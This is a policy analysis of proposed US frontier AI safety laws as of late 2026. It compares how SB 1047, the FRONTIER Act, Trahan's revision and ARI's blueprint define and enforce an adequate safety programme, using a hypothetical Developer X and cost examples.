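Suppose a developer that leaves out a $40 million safeguard and gets caught must buy it and stop selling its models until it works. If the chance of detection is 20%, buying the safeguard at the start is cheaper only if the halt would cost the company more than $160 million. At that point, getting caught costs $200 million including the safeguard, and 20% of that is $40 million. If the company loses all its revenue during the halt and never recovers it, the halt reaches $160 million in about three days for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, and in 117 days for X.

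A regulator would hesitate to close X for four months, and a court might find the closure excessive. Better detection would make such a long halt unnecessary. If a yearly audit raised the chance of detection to 80%, a halt of about a week, costing X $10 million, would be enough.

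## Adequacy tests now proposed for frontier AI

An agency can order a developer to correct its safety programme only if the law defines what counts as a failing. No US frontier AI statute had done so by December 2026, but lawmakers and campaigners had proposed several tests that would. The tests differ most in what happens to a developer that fails.

### California's vetoed duty of care

Unlike SB 53, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to "take reasonable care" to put safeguards in place against critical harms, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

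The bill listed four things for a court to consider: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these was conclusive. The company with the pathogen quiz would have done well on following its protocol, but badly on the protocol's quality and on investigating the risks. It would also have done badly on the comparison with similar developers, unless they relied on quizzes too.

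The penalties were weaker than the duty. In most cases the Attorney General could have sought one only after a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat, and a first penalty could not exceed 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If that computing power cost $100 million, the most the company could pay was $10 million, a quarter of the price of the $40 million safeguard. Newsom's main stated objection was that the bill picked out models by size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings. (These details need checking against the bill's final text and the veto message.)

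### How the FRONTIER Act defines adequacy

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill with an explicit adequacy test. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists six sponsors, three from each party.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) gives heavier duties to bigger companies. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish and follow a framework covering nine topics much like California's, and hire an auditor each year to check that it does. A "very large" developer, which has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period, must also hire a government-licensed IVO to judge whether its safety programme is adequate.

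The IVO examines the framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards, including those for models that only the company's staff use. It must decide whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both. The U.S. House of Representatives' discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had almost the same definition in June.

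This test compares all of a model's benefits with whatever risk remains. The Hand formula, as economists apply it, and the British test compare the cost of one more safeguard with the risk it would remove, so they can give very different results. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $1 billion a year and has a 0.4% yearly chance of causing the $10 billion harm. The benefits are 25 times the expected loss of $40 million a year, so the model passes. It would still pass if the developer had refused a $1,000 safeguard that would have halved the risk. On these figures, it would pass until the yearly chance of the harm reached 10%.

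The same test is strict when the possible harm is enormous. A model with a 0.01% yearly chance of starting a pandemic costing $10 trillion would fail, even if the developer had installed every existing safeguard. The British duty does little to stop an activity altogether, so the FRONTIER test would be useful as an outer limit. It is a poor main duty because it lets a developer with a valuable model leave out cheap precautions. A drafter could keep the definition and also require the developer to adopt every reasonably practicable safeguard.

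As with any test that counts a model's public benefits, a developer can pass more easily by exaggerating them.

The bill partly prevents Company B from excusing its own model by pointing to an unprotected model released by its rival, Company A. A developer may disregard information its model gives out if people can already find it elsewhere, but not if the only other sources are general-purpose AI models. However, another part of the definition covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and it doesn't repeat the exclusion for other models. B would argue that A's model had made the help public. Adding the exclusion there would rule out that argument.

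### Minimum requirements for frameworks

The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who has 180 days after enactment to issue minimum requirements for frameworks and must review them at least once a year. These requirements could matter more than the IVO's work because they apply to large developers as well as very large ones.

The requirements must address each of the nine topics, but the bill leaves their strictness to the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary could insist on measurable thresholds, a reason for each one, and tests in which the model has tools and many attempts, or could just restate the topics. Either approach would probably be lawful, since Congress would have expressly delegated the choice.

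The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes frameworks as "conforming to" the minimum requirements, but the section that requires developers to write a framework doesn't mention those requirements. The penalties apply to violations of that section. A court would probably still treat the regulations as binding, but a developer facing a fine of up to $1 million a day would argue otherwise. Adding "and the regulations under section 3(b)" would close this drafting gap.

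The other worry is that the implementing office will lack capacity. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the only basis for the Under Secretary's position is a single line in the bill's definitions. The bill sets no budget for the office beyond registration fees, which are meant to cover registration itself. Within the same 180 days, the new official must also write the rules for licensing IVOs and for deciding which changes to models and frameworks are significant. An office with so little money and time may well copy the companies' existing documents.

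### What follows a finding of inadequacy

The IVO reports at least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. If it finds the programme inadequate, it recommends corrections, and the bill then sets a timetable:

1. Within 14 days, the developer writes to the IVO describing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations.
2. Within another 7 days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
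3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The timetable ends there, and although the Under Secretary can order another assessment, nothing in the bill clearly obliges the developer to make the corrections. The developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing access, missing a report or making a material misrepresentation in its reply. It would therefore break the law by falsely promising to fix its tests, but probably not by truthfully replying that it disagreed and would change nothing.

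The verifier faces a clearer sanction than the developer. An IVO loses its licence if models it verified fall short of the acceptable level, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a much stronger reason to report weaknesses than developers have to fix them.

The government can intervene directly only when a catastrophic risk is "imminent". An IVO that finds such a risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison.

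How often the Secretary could use this power depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of sufficient harm, and an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". On a literal reading, a badly protected model creates a present risk from the day of its release, so the Secretary could act at once. A developer would reply that "imminent" must require something more than a catastrophic risk. That reply seems stronger, because a court is unlikely to treat an emergency power as one for routine use.

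Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the IVO model, supports the bill but, like the bill's critics, wants to give the government more tools to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

### The effect on state minimums

The July bill would also pre-empt (override) some state law. States could not adopt or enforce "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, third-party auditing or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

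Pre-emption would start immediately, but the federal duties would start later. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the state framework duties would end that day, and the federal framework duty would begin on 1 March 2028. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and licensed an IVO the same day, very large developers would have until 28 August 2028 to hire one. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to this gap in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* and expects the market for verifiers to take years to build.

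The bill's ban on false statements is also narrower than California's, because it covers only statements in a model's transparency report that the developer knows are inaccurate. Developer X calls its testing "appropriate" in its framework, so the federal ban would not apply. Under SB 53, a court can examine whether that description was reasonable. Pre-emption could therefore remove the provision of SB 53 that comes closest to an adequacy test.

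A duty to install reasonably practicable safeguards might survive, however, because it isn't a disclosure, audit or reporting rule. California could perhaps impose that duty but not send an auditor to check compliance. Developers would argue that the duty conflicted with the federal scheme, and the bill's text doesn't settle whether it does. The bill expressly preserves generally applicable law, so California's nuisance claim against OpenAI could continue.

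### Trahan's November revisions

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of a revised bill. The government could order a developer to correct its programme where it had not adequately reduced risk, which would fill the largest gap in the July text. The power matters more than any change to the definition, because an IVO's finding would then lead somewhere before a catastrophe was close. (The full bill was not public at the end of November, so the scope of this power needs checking when it appears.)

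The revision also replaces the pre-emption clause with "floor preemption". State laws more protective than the federal act would stand, and the act would override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). One question in the article is who would decide which laws are more protective. New York requires a framework to describe each topic "in detail". If the federal rules required measurable thresholds but less description, each law would be stricter on one point. Comparing the laws requirement by requirement would keep both stricter provisions, but comparing them as a whole could remove New York's wording because the federal act was stricter on thresholds.

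*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may advance the new version without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Trahan would have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats hold both chambers.

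### The ARI blueprint

ARI's plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, would apply to any developer that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It assigns the questions of compliance and adequacy to different judges.

Each framework would have to cover five risks: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each one, the developer must explain how it tests for the risk and why those tests are sufficient. It must also set thresholds in terms of model behaviour or test results. The company with the pathogen quiz could easily state its threshold but would struggle to explain why the quiz was sufficient.

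After developers file their first frameworks, a federal regulator sets minimum standards and updates them periodically, drawing on company commitments, government testing, independent research and inspection results. Industry practice counts as evidence of what is possible but doesn't limit what the regulator may require, which puts the rule from *The T. J. Hooper* into a statute. If one developer shows that a stronger safeguard works, the regulator can require it of all developers in the next update.

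ARI proposes minimums that can never fall, to prevent the kind of retreat that companies have made from their own frameworks. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if safety science improved, but only if the public kept the same margin of safety.

That condition is hard to apply. If the first standards required a test that turned out to be useless, the regulator could drop it only by showing that the margin of safety had not shrunk, and nobody can measure that margin well. Cautious officials might keep the useless test and add a better one, until developers were spending much of their time on obsolete work. A drafter could avoid this by specifying the protection that must not be reduced, such as "a novice gets no serious help with a pathogen", and letting the regulator replace any test with one at least as good at detecting a failure.

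Government examiners would do all the checking at first. If good private verifiers emerge, they could gradually take over much of the checking of whether developers follow their frameworks. Only the government could ever judge whether a framework is adequate. ARI reasons that this judgement shapes the next set of rules, so it is a public decision as well as a technical one. The government would also keep doing a share of every kind of examination so that its staff could still check a verifier's work.

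ARI defines adequacy as meeting the minimum standards in force, so those standards could become a checklist, as guidance can. The duty to explain why each test is sufficient partly prevents this, provided examiners are allowed to reject a weak explanation even when every listed test is present.

ARI's strongest provision covers disputes over whether a safeguard is adequate, where it says the response should be "to halt further development or deployment until the dispute is resolved". Delay would cost the developer money, which gives it a reason to produce evidence quickly. But an official could also stop a model for weeks by raising a weak objection. ARI limits its separate emergency power much more carefully. An order lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it, and the court needs substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Disputes over adequacy also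 need a deadline and an independent decision.

### Proposals at an earlier stage

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that outside evaluators publish any disagreement with a developer's risk assessment. This approach relies on publicity and would be a sensible addition to any of the other proposals, but on its own it leaves the decision with the developer.

In September 2026, senators were reportedly negotiating a duty of care for frontier developers. Unless they also let an agency define the duty, courts will decide what it requires, mostly after something has gone wrong. Lau and colleagues report that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, in November. Australia's government announced its own plan the same month.

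The table leaves out proposals that are still negotiations, outlines or plans.

| Proposal | Operative words | Who fills them in | Who judges | If the programme is inadequate | What stops a trivial programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | "Reasonable care" | Courts, using four factors | A court | Penalty, mostly after harm or an imminent threat | The protocol's quality is a factor |
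| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Benefits "outweigh" catastrophic risk | The Under Secretary's rules and the IVO's licensed methods | An IVO, for very large developers only | Published finding; suspension only if the risk is imminent | Federal minimums, if they are demanding |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Risk adequately reduced | Awaits full text | Awaits full text | Correction order | Correction orders and stricter state laws |
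| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | The developer's assessed level of risk | The developer | Outside evaluators | Published disagreement | Access to models and the unredacted risk report |
| ARI blueprint, August 2026 | Federal standards that "define adequacy" | A federal regulator | Government only | Penalty, or a halt while adequacy is in dispute | Reasons for each test; minimums that cannot fall |

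### Developer X under three of the proposals

The assessor found three main faults at Developer X: a badly run cyber evaluation, late test reports and too few people to read its monitoring alerts. The proposals would treat these faults differently.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, nobody would have to check for most of the shortcomings in X's safety programme. X earns about $500 million a year, or $1.5 billion over three years, well below the $5 billion that triggers an assessment by an IVO. If it has spent $1 billion on AI development, it is a large developer and needs only the yearly compliance audit. Its framework contains few commitments specific enough to break, so the auditor would probably report substantial compliance, perhaps with a criticism of its internal controls.

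The Under Secretary's minimum requirements could change this result. If they called for measurable thresholds, X would have to write some, and the auditor could then check whether X applied them. If they only restated the nine topics, X could leave its twelve pages unchanged.

Suppose X were ten times larger and had spent enough to count as very large. An IVO would probably find what the assessor found and recommend that X repeat its other 100 evaluations with better prompting. X could reply within 14 days that it "intends to review its testing approach". The IVO would call this reply inadequate a week later, and X would publish a summary of the criticism. X could then keep selling the model unless the Secretary found the risk imminent.

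Under Trahan's revision, the government could order the larger X to repeat the evaluations. To withstand the objection in *LabMD*, the order would have to name the tests and the deadline. The government could issue such an order to X at its real, smaller size only if the final text covers developers like it. The real X may be the company that most needs such an order, because the size of its safety team has little to do with how dangerous its models are.

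Examiners would find X's failings earliest under the ARI blueprint. The blueprint covers X if X spent $100 million on training last year, and an examiner would fail X's framework on first reading because it has no thresholds. Government testers would then try the cyber tasks themselves. If X disputed whether it needed safeguards on a model that solves 11 of the 25 tasks, it would have to stop deploying the model until the dispute was settled. The late test reports would count against X under any standard that required testing before release. The blueprint sets no amounts for penalties, so the pause might cost X more than any fine.

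### The case for other approaches

ARI claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, the government is already judging adequacy, which weakens the argument from people who prefer disclosure that officials should gather evidence first because nobody yet knows enough to define adequacy. A statute would then require the government to publish its test and would give developers a way to challenge the result.

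Disclosure bills can also meet strong political opposition. Utah's HB 286 would mostly have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House told the state senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the bill died. A legislature that expects this much opposition to a mild bill may as well propose a more useful one. Supporters of disclosure are still right that the first standards will contain mistakes. Yearly reviews would help, as would ARI's proposal that the whole regime expire after nine years unless Congress renews it.

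Others prefer detailed rules, because rules let a company plan. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, replies that writing "the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work" for a technology that changes this fast. He is probably right about tests for loss of control and wrong about ordinary security, where experts could write useful rules within 180 days. The FRONTIER Act could accommodate both approaches through its minimum requirements. Its main weakness is that it has no general duty covering what the rules leave out. The IVO must assess whether a very large developer achieves an acceptable level of safety, but the bill does not require the developer to achieve it.

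Supporters of liability want courts to enforce adequacy by awarding damages. The FRONTIER Act keeps generally applicable state law, and ARI's blueprint gives developers no immunity for passing an examination, so developers could still be sued under either. The July bill would, however, protect the verifiers. A licensed IVO could be sued over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed only if its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and the victim would need clear and convincing evidence. The only penalty an IVO would risk for carelessness is losing its licence.

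The reason for the shield is that few firms would agree to assess a model if one mistake could expose them to a $10 billion claim, and a market with no verifiers protects nobody. ARI's better compromise would allow limited protection while government examiners are doing the same work, then withdraw it as the public comes to depend on the private verifiers.

The argument over state law is partly about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and covers AI laws in general, whereas a frontier safety law binds a handful of very rich companies.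 One of them, OpenAI, has already written a single framework for three states.

The group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, has a better point about consistency. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his warning that states may define the same products differently, so that a company cannot tell which rules apply. A federal minimum does not solve this problem, because any state may still set stricter rules using its own definitions. Federal law could reduce the problem by requiring states to use its definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk, while leaving them free to demand more protection.

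Supporters of state law reply that Congress may set the minimum too low and then leave it there. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Even Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill and opposes broad pre-emption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. That division is reasonable if the federal test is demanding. But under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a state that gave up its power to demand audits would get in return a finding that the developer could ignore.
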